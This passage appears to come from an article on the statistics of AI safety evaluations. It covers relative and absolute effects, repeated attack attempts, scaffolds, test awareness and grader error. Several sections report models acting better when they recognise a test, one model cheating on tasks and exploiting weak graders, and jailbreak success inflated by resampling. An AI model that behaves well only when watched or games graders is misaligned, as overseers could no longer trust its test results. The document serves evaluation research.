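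Odds ratios are also easy to misread as relative risks. After adjusting for model, dataset and type of question, Afrasyab reports an odds ratio of 0.22 for the evidence prompt. A reader who made this mistake would conclude that the prompt removed 78 percent of unsafe answers, when it removed half. The two measures are close only when failures are rare, as they were for Grok, which had an odds ratio of 0.44 and a relative risk of 0.47.

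### Why rises look bigger than falls

A failure rate can't fall by more than 100 percent, but it can rise by much more. Going from 10 to 5 percent is a change of −50 percent, and going back is a change of +100 percent. Corliss and colleagues recognise that this distorts their charts, but they get the size of the distortion wrong. They write that a doubling lies four times as far from zero as a halving, when it lies twice as far. For any factor k, a k-fold rise is at k − 1 and a k-fold fall is at 1 − 1/k, so

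(k − 1) / (1 − 1/k) = k

The factor of four applies to a quadrupling and a quartering, which are at +300 and −75 percent.

The baseline also limits how much a failure rate can rise in relative terms. The rate can't exceed 100 percent, so Gemini's could have risen by at most 24 percent, while Grok's could have risen by more than 700 percent. A chart of interventions that backfire would therefore tend to put tests with low baselines at the top. Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend the *switch relative risk*, which avoids this by dividing a fall by the baseline share of unsafe answers and a rise by the baseline share of safe ones. The result always lies between −100 and +100 percent.

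In the clinical study, one control prompt told the models to commit to a definitive answer. It raised the share of unsafe answers to 79.8 percent, from 37.7 percent with a neutral prompt that had the same headings. That is a relative increase of 112 percent, but the switch relative risk is +68 percent because the share of safe answers fell by 68 percent.

Another solution is the *log ratio*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the treated rate to the baseline rate. Halving the rate gives −0.69, and doubling it gives +0.69. Log ratios also make it easy to combine interventions. If one filter removes 60 percent of failures and a second removes half of the rest, 20 percent remain, and the log ratio of the pair is the sum of the two filters' log ratios. Adding the percentages would give an impossible reduction of 110 percent.

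Corliss and colleagues decided against a logarithmic axis because they want readers to compare effects by their distance from zero, so that a 60 percent reduction looks twice as large as a 30 percent one. This works for modest effects but hides differences between very strong ones. Interventions that remove 90 and 99 percent of failures look close together on a percentage axis, although the first leaves ten times as many failures as the second. On a log scale, the second effect is twice as large as the first. The choice of scale changes how a chart looks, but it doesn't change the order of the observed reductions or of the least bounds.

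### Standardised differences and Simpson's critique

Corliss and colleagues rejected Cohen's d, which measures an effect in standard deviations, because the result has no real-world meaning. Cohen's d is also a problem for yes/no outcomes because the standard deviation depends on the failure rate. A fall from 50 to 25 percent gives a d of about −0.53, while a fall from 2 to 1 percent gives about −0.08. Both interventions halve the failures, but d makes the one that prevents rare failures look almost useless.

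Education researchers have used d for rankings, much as contra-analysis does, and those rankings have influenced policy. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, publishes a toolkit that compares teaching methods by their average standardised effect, and nearly two thirds of school leaders consult it. Simpson argues in *The misdirection of public policy* that such league tables actually rank areas of research by how easily researchers can design sensitive studies in them.

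Simpson argues that d depends partly on which pupils are studied. In a simulation where an intervention raises every pupil's score by the same amount, d averages 0.5 in studies of the whole year group and 0.65 to 0.7 in studies of separate ability groups. Pupils within an ability group differ less from one another, so the standard deviation used to calculate d is smaller. Adding questions to a test can also raise d, because a longer test measures each pupil more precisely.

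In an AI evaluation, averaging repeated runs can change the standardized difference, d, even when the filter and the prompts stay the same. Suppose a filter lowers failures from 30 to 12 percent, and repeated runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the difference by the control arm's standard deviation gives a d of about −0.39 with one run per prompt, but about −0.53 if ten runs are averaged for each prompt first. The relative difference is −60 percent in both cases.

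Dividing by the baseline therefore avoids two of Simpson's objections, but two others still apply. A test aimed closely at what an intervention teaches will show a larger effect than a general test. Simpson cites a meta-analysis of critical thinking lessons in which the average effect was 0.24 on standard tests and 0.53 on non-standard ones, which researchers often design themselves. The effect also depends on what the control group received. Simpson says this affects raw differences too, and it affects relative differences for the same reason.

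Simpson's *Princesses are bigger than Elephants* compares the mistake of ranking interventions by effect size across unlike studies to judging the size of animals by how much of a photograph they fill. Princesses fill more of the frame than elephants because photographers stand closer to them. The analogy also applies to contra-analysis, because dividing by the baseline corrects for only one of the differences between evaluations.

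### Choosing the control arm

Simpson's clearest example of how the choice of control group changes an effect size is a trial of a numeracy programme taught in individual lessons. The programme's effect size was 0.21 when compared with ordinary teaching, but about −0.05 when compared with the same amount of individual teaching on whatever the teaching assistants chose. The lessons seem to have helped because they were individual, and the programme's content added nothing measurable.

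The clinical study shows something similar. The table sets the evidence prompt's 22.9 percent of unsafe answers on the 120 shared items against each of the other three prompts:

| Control prompt | Unsafe answers with control | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | −23.8 points | −51% |
| Neutral, same headings | 37.7% | −14.8 points | −39% |
| Same headings, must commit to an answer | 79.8% | −56.9 points | −71% |

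The first row is for a hospital that now uses the standard prompt and wants to know what would happen if it switched. The second is for a researcher who wants to know whether the instruction to hold back has any effect beyond that of the headings. The third shows how much a team could inflate its result by choosing a bad control, since few hospitals would tell a model to commit to a diagnosis regardless of the evidence.

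How much each change contributed to the improvement also depends on the scale. Afrasyab attributes about 38 percent of the benefit to the headings and 62 percent to the instruction to hold back, based on absolute reductions of 9.0 and 14.8 points. With log ratios, the headings account for only 30 percent, because they produced the first part of the fall, when the failure rate was higher and each point was a smaller share of it.

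Published AI studies rarely use the same baseline. One team might test a filter on a bare model, while another tests it on a model that already has safety training and a cautious system prompt. Suppose a short warning in the prompt lowers the email assistant's failure rate from 30 to 15 percent, and adding the filter lowers it to 12 percent. A team that compares the assistant with both safeguards to the assistant with neither reports a 60 percent reduction. A team that includes the warning in both arms reports a 20 percent reduction from the filter. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures what the filter adds to the warning.

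A contra-analysis chart should describe what each control arm contained, and should rank together only results whose controls were chosen to answer the same question. Simpson found education rankings in which one study's treatment was another study's control. Similarly, the neutral prompt is the control for the evidence prompt, but it would also qualify as an intervention, because it led to 19 percent fewer unsafe answers than the standard prompt.

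## How prompts, attempts, scaffolding and test awareness change the effect

The relative difference can vary between two tests of the same intervention, even when both teams chose sensible control arms. Suppose two teams test the same email filter on the same assistant, but one team lets the outsider send each hidden instruction fifty times and records a failure if any attempt works. The filter will probably score worse on that test.

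Dividing by the baseline corrects for a change in the test only if the change moves both arms in proportion. Say that a change multiplies the control arm's failure rate by kC and the treated arm's by kT. Then

new treated rate / new control rate = (kT / kC) × (old treated rate / old control rate)

If harder prompts double the control rate (kC = 2) and triple the treated rate (kT = 3), a 60 percent reduction shrinks to 40 percent. For most differences between tests, only an experiment can show whether kT equals kC, but when the tests differ in the number of attempts, arithmetic gives most of the answer.

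### What two rates must have in common

People who attack AI models to find their weaknesses usually report an *attack success rate*. Chouldechova and colleagues think the name is misleading, because the rate is normally the share of harmful requests that got an answer, not the share of attempts that worked. A team can raise it by making more attempts at each request.

They describe the quantity such a rate is meant to measure by the criteria for success, the distribution of requests that attackers care about, the attackers' resources and other conditions, and the rule that combines several attempts into one verdict. Two rates are comparable if these choices define quantities worth comparing and each test measures its own quantity accurately. Grading errors mostly reduce accuracy, while the rest of this section is mostly about differences in which quantity is measured. Kaur makes the related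 point that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the way testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling procedure, so changing any of the last four can change the rate for the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on one model, in which one method had many more attempts than the other. The study reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that the first method was more effective. But the first method had 392 responses to each request, and its rate effectively counted a request as a success if any response succeeded. The second method had one response per request. A request that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time, so these two rates don't show which method is better.

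They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent the 160 requests from another published comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison, and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the comparison's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 percent with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60 percent. Different graders produced the 83 and the 88, so the gap between them means little. Still, repetition alone succeeded so often that it is hard to attribute a high success rate to the jailbreak itself.

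A mismatch like this would be worse between the two arms of a single intervention study. If the control arm allowed 392 attempts and the treated arm allowed one, an intervention with no effect could appear to cut failures from nearly 100 percent to 2 percent.

### Any failure in K attempts

Now suppose that both arms allow the same number of attempts, K. If each attempt produces the unwanted behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts are safe with probability (1 − p)^K. The test records a failure if at least one is not, so

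failure rate with K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Take an intervention that halves p from 2 to 1 percent:

| Attempts per item | Control arm | Treated arm | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | −1.0 points | −50% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | −8.7 points | −48% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% | −24.1 points | −38% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | −23.3 points | −27% |
| 392 | almost 100% | 98.1% | −1.9 points | −2% |

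With few attempts, the failure rate in each arm is close to Kp, the number of attempts times the failure rate per attempt, so K cancels in the ratio between arms. With many attempts, both rates approach 100 percent and there is almost no difference between them. The absolute difference also varies with the number of attempts, growing until about 70 attempts and then shrinking.

All five figures are correct. If an outsider can freely resend a hidden instruction until it works, halving the chance per attempt gives little protection, which −2 percent fairly reflects. The relevant figure is −50 percent if the assistant will see each instruction only once. A ranking misleads when it compares one team's result at one attempt with another team's at 392, because the first team's intervention will land near the top of the chart and the second's near the bottom even if the first is no better.

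It is tempting to convert every result back to a single attempt:

p = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(1/K)

This recovers the single-attempt rates of 2 and 1 percent from the rates at 50 attempts, but only because every item in the example has the same p, which isn't true of real prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 40 cause the model to fail half the time and the other 960 never do. The failure rate at one attempt is again 2 percent. Intervention A lowers the chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent on each of the 40 risky prompts. Intervention B lowers it to zero on 20 of them and doesn't change it on the other 20.

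| Attempts per prompt | Control arm | A | B | A's relative difference | B's relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | −50% | −50% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% | −21% | −50% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% | −50% |

The two interventions tie at one attempt, but at fifty attempts A appears to have no effect, while B keeps its full effect. The conversion formula fails here as well, because it would convert the control arm's 4 percent at fifty attempts to 0.08 percent per attempt, when the true average is 2 percent. A team can convert a rate from one number of attempts to another only if it has kept the result of every attempt for every prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't even say clearly how they computed their rates.

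There is evidence that prompts differ this much. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran 100 requests under 49 sampling settings, the success rate at one attempt stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the output more random. The more random settings gave more requests a small chance of success instead of practically none, and repeated attempts magnified that chance. Two tests can therefore have the same baseline success rate at one attempt but different rates at fifty.

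Medical models also tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer each radiology question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and took the majority answer. When the models had no supporting text, voting lowered the rate of high-risk errors (wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient) only from 9.4 to 9.1 percent. Voting would have removed most of the errors if they had occurred only rarely on each question.

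### Prompts that make the wrong answer right

The choice of prompts most obviously affects the ratio when some prompts don't belong in the test. Ten of the 160 requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one, clearly wouldn't for two, and would be borderline for seven.

Harmless prompts that a sensible model would answer with or without the intervention add the same number of "failures" to both arms. This shrinks the relative difference, as the faulty messages did in the email example. An intervention that makes the model refuse everything would still score −100 percent on the same test. Including such prompts therefore favours crude interventions over precise ones, and dividing by the baseline doesn't correct this.

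### System prompts and kinds of request

When the prompts are valid, only data can show whether both arms move in proportion. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) provide unusually good data on this in *Lumen-bench*. They gave 30 models tools for office work and asked them to do plainly wrong things, such as hiding female applicants from a hiring manager. Each of the 108 scenarios came in five languages and six versions, one without social pressure and the others with different kinds of it. Each model faced every combination under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The neutral prompt described the assistant's role and abilities. The ethical prompt added an instruction to weigh requests carefully, refuse unethical ones and explain why.

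The ethical prompt is a safety intervention, and the neutral prompt is its control. Across roughly 194,000 trials, the rate of harmful actions fell from 13.64 percent with the neutral prompt to 2.76 percent with the ethical prompt, a relative reduction of 80 percent.

Bonás and colleagues also report that switching from the ethical to the neutral prompt multiplies the odds of a harmful action by 11.47, but the two pooled rates imply an odds ratio of only about 5.6. Most of the gap arises because the 11.47 comes from a regression that compares each model with itself. The pooled rates combine models that almost never fail with models that fail all the time, which moves the odds ratio towards 1.

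The request categories in *Lumen-bench* have very different baselines, so each can serve as a small, separate test of the same intervention. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates for five of the eleven categories.

| Category of request | Neutral prompt | Ethical prompt | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and non-discrimination | 21.2% | 4.8% | −16.4 points | −77% |
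| Whistleblowing | 14.4% | 3.8% | −10.5 points | −73% |
| Privacy | 11.6% | 1.9% | −9.7 points | −84% |
| Loyalty conflicts | 7.1% | 1.0% | −6.1 points | −86% |
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 0.5% | −6.3 points | −92% |

The relative difference varies much less than the absolute one, which varies by a factor of 2.7. It is also similar across the six kinds of social pressure, with reductions between 75 percent (when the user claims someone has already approved the request) and 84 percent (when the user says everybody does it). This consistency is the best support here for dividing by the baseline.

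But the proportional reduction varies across the eleven categories, from 73 to 92 percent, and is largest in the category with the lowest baseline. The ethical prompt would rank above a rival with an 85 percent reduction if it were tested only on sycophancy, but below a rival with a 75 percent reduction if it were tested only on whistleblowing. Differences of ten or fifteen points between interventions tested on different kinds of request should therefore carry little weight, even if their intervals are narrow.

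An intervention's average effect can be stable even when its effect on a single model is not. Five of the 30 models account for 70 percent of all the harmful actions, so the pooled effect mostly describes those five. Under the ethical prompt, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, took the harmful action on 1.2 percent of English requests and 40.2 percent of Hindi requests. Even if it had taken the harmful action on every Hindi request under the neutral prompt, the ethical prompt would have prevented only about 60 percent of its harmful actions in that language. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in 6,480 trials each, so this test can't measure how much an intervention reduces harmful actions in those models.

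### What the model has to work with

A deployed model often gets more than a question and a system prompt. Wind and colleagues tested 34 medical models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In one, the models answered from memory. In the others, they also received a clinician's short explanation, the same explanation plus one distracting sentence, reference text from a single search, a report from a multi-step search, or as much reference text as would fit.

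The clinician's explanation cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 percent, a 78 percent reduction. Whoever wrote it knew the correct answer, so the result shows what perfect evidence could do, not what a hospital could deploy. Adding one distracting sentence raised the error rate to 3.5 percent, which lowered the reduction to 71 percent.

The other three conditions are realistic interventions. Besides high-risk errors, Wind and colleagues counted answers that contradicted the clinician's explanation and "dangerous overconfidence", meaning risky wrong answers that a model kept giving when asked repeatedly. Here are the changes in the average rates relative to answering from memory:

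| Intervention | High-risk errors | Contradictions | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | −20% | −8% | −29% |
| Multi-step search | −14% | −29% | 0% |
| As much text as fits | −12% | −9% | −25% |

Multi-step search ranks second, first and last in the three columns. A paper could report any of these columns as "safety errors", and all three come from the same models and questions.

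The zero for multi-step search also hides differences between models. Dangerous overconfidence fell in 14 models, rose in 18 and stayed the same in two, so there is no common ratio that a test on one model could estimate for the others. The clinician's explanation reduced dangerous overconfidence in all 34 models, so at least the direction of its effect would carry over from one model to another.

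### Scaffolds

Multi-step search is already a kind of scaffold. The largest controlled comparison of scaffolds on safety tests is in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which ran six models on four benchmarks and scored 60,112 responses. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- a loop in which the model could reason and use simple tools such as a calculator
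- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviewed the draft for safety and accuracy and the first copy could revise it once
- a "map-reduce" scaffold, which split a question into parts, sent each part to a separate call of the model, and had a final call assemble the answer.

On average across models, the loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which the study counts as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The figures for individual models are more relevant to a ranking. The table converts the study's shares of safe answers to failure rates.

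| Model | Direct | With critic | Relative difference | With map-reduce | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 10.6% | +2% | 9.6% | −8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 16.1% | +9% | 30.3% | +105% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.6% | 30.5% | +15% | 33.5% | +26% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 27.1% | 31.0% | +14% | 33.2% | +23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.8% | 29.2% | −2% | 44.9% | +51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 29.2% | −12% | 32.1% | −3% |

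(Gemini's rates leave out sycophancy, the benchmark with the most failures, so its baseline isn't comparable with the others.)

The critic is itself a safety intervention, since its job is to catch unsafe drafts. It removed 12 percent of failures on Llama 4 but increased them by 15 percent on GPT-5.2, so developers who tested it on different models would report opposite effects. The effect also varied by benchmark. Averaged over models, the critic lowered the share of untruthful answers from 16.5 to 12.4 percent, removing a quarter of the failures, but it removed only about 3 percent of failures on sycophancy.

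Map-reduce doubled Claude Opus's failures but hardly changed Llama 4's. On the sycophancy questions alone, it made Opus worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8 points.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* compares scaffolds, so its results don't directly show how a scaffold changes the effect of another intervention. Measuring that would require running the intervention and its control under every scaffold. But the results make it hard to assume that a scaffold would change failures with and without the intervention by the same factor. A scaffold that multiplies one model's failures by 2 and another's by 0.9 could easily affect a model just as differently before and after safety training.

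Part of the map-reduce effect comes from a change in the questions, not in the models' safety. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls were answering an open question. A follow-up experiment put the same questions to five models with and without the options. On the bias benchmark, 94.3 percent of answers were safe with the options and 99.2 percent without them. A contra-analysis chart would show removing the options as an intervention that eliminates about 85 percent of biased answers. Some of the gap may come from grading, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the open ones.

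What a test can count depends on whether the model has tools. In about 9 percent of the harmful actions in *Lumen-bench*, the model refused or objected on ethical grounds but carried out the request anyway. For Llama 4 Scout, this was true of 137 out of 231 harmful actions. Bonás and colleagues caution that the frequency is uncertain, because their grader agreed only moderately with a human about which cases belonged in this group. Still, an intervention that taught a model to object more often would do well on a test that scores only the text, and it might not change the model's actions at all.

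### Test awareness

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. An intervention can then lower the measured failure rate without making the model any safer in use, by making it better at spotting tests. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises, and let f₁ and f₀ be its failure rates when it does and doesn't recognise the test:

measured failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

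Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of the runs it recognises as tests and 40 percent of the rest. It recognises 20 percent of test runs, so its measured failure rate is 33 percent. More training raises the share it recognises to 80 percent and changes nothing else. The measured failure rate drops to 12 percent, a reduction of 64 percent, but the model still fails 40 percent of the time in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise.

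Test awareness is less of a problem when it is equal in both arms. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of runs as tests, never fails on those, and fails on the rest at rate f₀. The measured failure rate is then (1 − a) × f₀, and the factor 1 − a cancels in the ratio between arms. If the model recognises half the runs both before and after an intervention, the relative difference is the same as if it recognised none, but the absolute difference is half as large.

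High awareness makes this cancellation fragile. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't mean acting on it. But if a model did behave perfectly whenever it considered this, only 8 of 200 test runs would give any information about its behaviour in use, and an intervention could halve the measured failures just by raising the share from 96 to 98 percent.

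A small experiment shows how much a comparison can change when models recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a writer on the forum LessWrong, put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment that tempts a model to cheat on its task. In half of the conditions, the prompt began with the line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows how often each version cheated, with the relative differences added.

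| | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −7% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −79% |
| Change from 5.1 to 5.2 | −40% | −87% | |

The proportional fall is much larger when the prompt mentions a benchmark. If the newer version had only become more honest, we would expect similar falls in both columns, so at least some of Fable 5.2's good behaviour is a response to signs of a test. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the 40 percent in the other column has the same cause, because the environment was an obvious trap even without the line about a benchmark.

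Two other observations by peralice suggest that recognizing the traps explains much of Fable 5.2's low cheating rate. On a benchmark of such traps, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest rate. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with unintended exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A chart based on the traps would therefore show a two-thirds reduction that may not hold in ordinary use. Peralice calls the results very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and the added line was tried in only one environment.

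OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

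They then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, because the model could learn from it both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measures behaviour. That is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

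If it is right, the share a in the formula is too simple. A model can know that it is in a test and still misjudge what the test is about, and a safety intervention could improve its guesses. For instance, training on many examples of forbidden shortcuts might teach a model what safety tests usually look for, as well as to avoid shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

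Comparing the arms only on runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test is an imperfect way to separate greater safety from better test recognition. First, an intervention that improves recognition also changes which runs remain. The treated model will have spotted all but the most realistic tests, so its behaviour on those is compared with the control model's behaviour on a wider mix. Second, a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment, at least in some layers, and AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

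A team learns more by changing the model's beliefs on purpose. It could run both arms with and without a statement of what the test measures, as in the Fable table, and check whether the relative difference stays the same. If it does, recognizing the test probably isn't driving the effect. Otherwise, the team should report both results.

Adding more tests of the same kind won't help. Kaur notes that if a model switches to a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, the combined results can't reveal more than that strategy does. Evidence has to come from situations that the model takes for real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is one example, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment, as well as simulated deployment, alongside its fixed tests. Few outside researchers have access to such data. According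 to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

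## How grader errors change the measured effect

Even if both arms of a study use the same model, prompts, scaffold and number of attempts, a grader still has to decide which outputs are failures, and it can miss a failure or flag an acceptable output. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true failures that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes.

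Let p be the true failure rate. The grader flags a share Se of the failures and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of everything else, so

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

With J for Se + Sp − 1, this becomes (1 − Sp) + J × p. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flags outputs at random has a J of 0. If the grader makes the same errors in both arms, and pC and pT are the true rates in the control and treated arms, then

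observed relative difference = J × (pT − pC) / ((1 − Sp) + J × pC)

### Missed failures cancel and false alarms don't

Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the email assistant's failures. It counts 30 failures without the filter and 12 with it, instead of 60 and 24. The relative difference is still −60 percent, but the absolute difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In the formula, a specificity of 1 makes J equal to Se, which cancels out of the ratio. This is an advantage of the relative measure, because graders often miss failures and the number missed may be unknown. The only drawback is a wider interval, because the counts are smaller.

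False alarms raise the failure counts in both arms, as the faulty test emails did, so they don't cancel in the ratio. The next table shows the results from graders that catch every failure but differ in specificity, when the true failure rate falls from 10 to 5 percent.

| Specificity | Observed, control | Observed, treated | Absolute difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0% | 5.0% | −5.0 points | −50% |
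| 0.98 | 11.8% | 6.9% | −4.9 points | −42% |
| 0.90 | 19.0% | 14.5% | −4.5 points | −24% |
| 0.55 | 50.5% | 47.8% | −2.8 points | −5% |

A grader that correctly passes 98 percent of acceptable outputs barely changes the absolute difference. But it reduces the measured relative effect by a sixth, because about 15 percent of the failures it counts in the control arm are false alarms.

A grader's false positives shrink the measured effect more when failures are rare. With a specificity of 0.98, a fall in the true failure rate from 50 to 25 percent is measured as a 48 percent reduction, but a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent is measured as only a 16 percent reduction. Interventions that each halve the true failure rate would therefore rank far apart if their starting rates differed this much, even if the same grader scored them all.

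As long as J is positive, grader errors that are equal in both arms pull the relative difference towards zero and never reverse its sign. Ranking interventions by the end of the interval nearest zero then understates their effects, some much more than others, though this is safer than overstating them.

### Two graders for the clinical study

Changing the grader nearly halved the measured effect in the clinical prompting study. With GPT-5.4-nano as the grader, the evidence prompt's reduction was 24.7 percentage points. Afrasyab then had Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company, grade the same 1,200 pairs of answers with the same rubric, and the reduction was 13.1 points.

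The two graders agreed on 67 percent of 3,534 answers, including those from a separate test with contradictory evidence. Cohen's kappa was only 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In almost all the disagreements, only the first grader called the answer unsafe. This happened for 1,147 answers, compared with 15 that only the second grader called unsafe.

The relative effect was larger under the second grader than under the first, although the second grader's reduction of 13.1 percentage points may look weaker. Afrasyab doesn't report the second grader's failure rate in each arm, and the study's repository is available only on request, but the published figures are enough to calculate a minimum relative reduction. Given the counts of disagreements, a kappa of 0.19 means that the second grader flagged about 7 percent of all answers, or at most about 257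 after allowing for rounding. A reduction of 13.1 points on 1,200 pairs is 157 answers. Even if all 257 flags were in the main comparison, at most about 207 could be in the control arm, with 50 in the treated arm. The relative reduction is therefore at least about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent under the first grader.

So changing the grader nearly halves the absolute effect and makes the relative effect much larger. That is what we would expect if the first grader raised many false alarms, and the physicians who reviewed some of the answers think it did. Two of them could judge 46 answers that only the first grader had flagged, and they considered all 46 safe. (Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings of that set. This reviewer had called 88 percent of the answers unsafe, after 6 percent in an earlier set, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them.)

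Those answers couldn't show how many unsafe ones the first grader missed, so all three physicians also rated a set chosen to contain more unsafe answers. Of the 66 answers they could judge, a majority of the physicians called six unsafe. The first grader had flagged all six, for a sensitivity of 1.00, but with so few cases the 95 percent interval extends down to 0.61. It had passed only 55 percent of the safe answers. The second grader had scored 44 of the 66, with a specificity of 0.98, but only one of those was unsafe, too few to estimate its sensitivity.

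A specificity of 0.55 can't be right for the whole study. A grader that flags 45 percent of safe answers would report a 45 percent failure rate even if every answer were safe. The control arm's 49.3 percent is just above that minimum, but the treated arm's 24.7 percent is far below it. Even at a specificity of 0.67, the upper end of the interval, the minimum would be 33 percent. If the first grader caught every unsafe answer, its specificity in the treated arm must have been at least 0.75.

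Either the grader's errors differ between the arms, or the physicians' estimate doesn't carry over to the main sample, or both. The physicians' set included answers to a prompt that told models to commit to a diagnosis, but the main comparison did not. The evidence prompt also makes a model list what is unknown, which may make safe answers easier to recognise. If so, part of the measured reduction comes from fewer false alarms. Afrasyab acknowledges that prompt-dependent bias could distort the study's breakdown of the effect.

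The first grader's errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. The share of answers it called unsafe was 54 percentage points higher than the second grader's for Gemini, but only about 5 points higher for Grok. False alarms may explain why Gemini had the smallest relative fall of the four models under the first grader. In the test with contradictory evidence, the evidence prompt appeared to make Gemini less safe under the first grader and safer under the second.

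### When errors differ between arms

When a grader's error rates differ between arms, they can make an effect appear where there is none. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail half the time. A grader is right about 80 percent of each model's outputs, but its sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.70 on the first model and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second, so it reports failure rates of 0.60 and 0.46. If the two were the same model before and after safety training, the training would appear to have removed 23 percent of failures.

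Missed failures cancel out of the relative effect only if the grader misses the same share of them in both arms. Suppose that a grader raises no false alarms and catches 90 percent of failures in the control arm. If an intervention leaves the failure rate unchanged but makes the failures subtler, so that the grader catches only 60 percent of them, the measured failure rate drops by a third.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several published reports of graders making uneven errors. Graders often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Measured attack success rates fall as a model's answers get longer, plausibly because graders make different errors on long and short text. Models used as graders tend to favour their own output. Attacks that append gibberish to a request may produce nonsensical answers,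 which common graders sometimes count as successes. Safety interventions also change the length, tone and wording of answers, so a grader's error rates need to be checked with and without the intervention rather than assumed equal.

A grader that agrees closely with human raters can still produce a false effect. In simulations by Arawjo, statistical tests on raw yes/no verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37 percent of the time when kappa was 0.81, a level of agreement that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". One cause is that the grader's errors can favour one arm even when overall agreement is high.

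Arawjo also found a false effect in real data, using 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI graders agreed with the human raters' scores at a kappa of 0.66, but it differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002) because the graders overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

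Uneven errors can also hide a real effect. In a simulated example, a new prompt made answers better but shorter, and the grader gave longer answers higher scores. The true improvement was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the grader measured a loss of 0.08 points, even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know a grader's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true failure rate. Epidemiologists have done this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

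corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as graders. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both humans and the grader have labelled.

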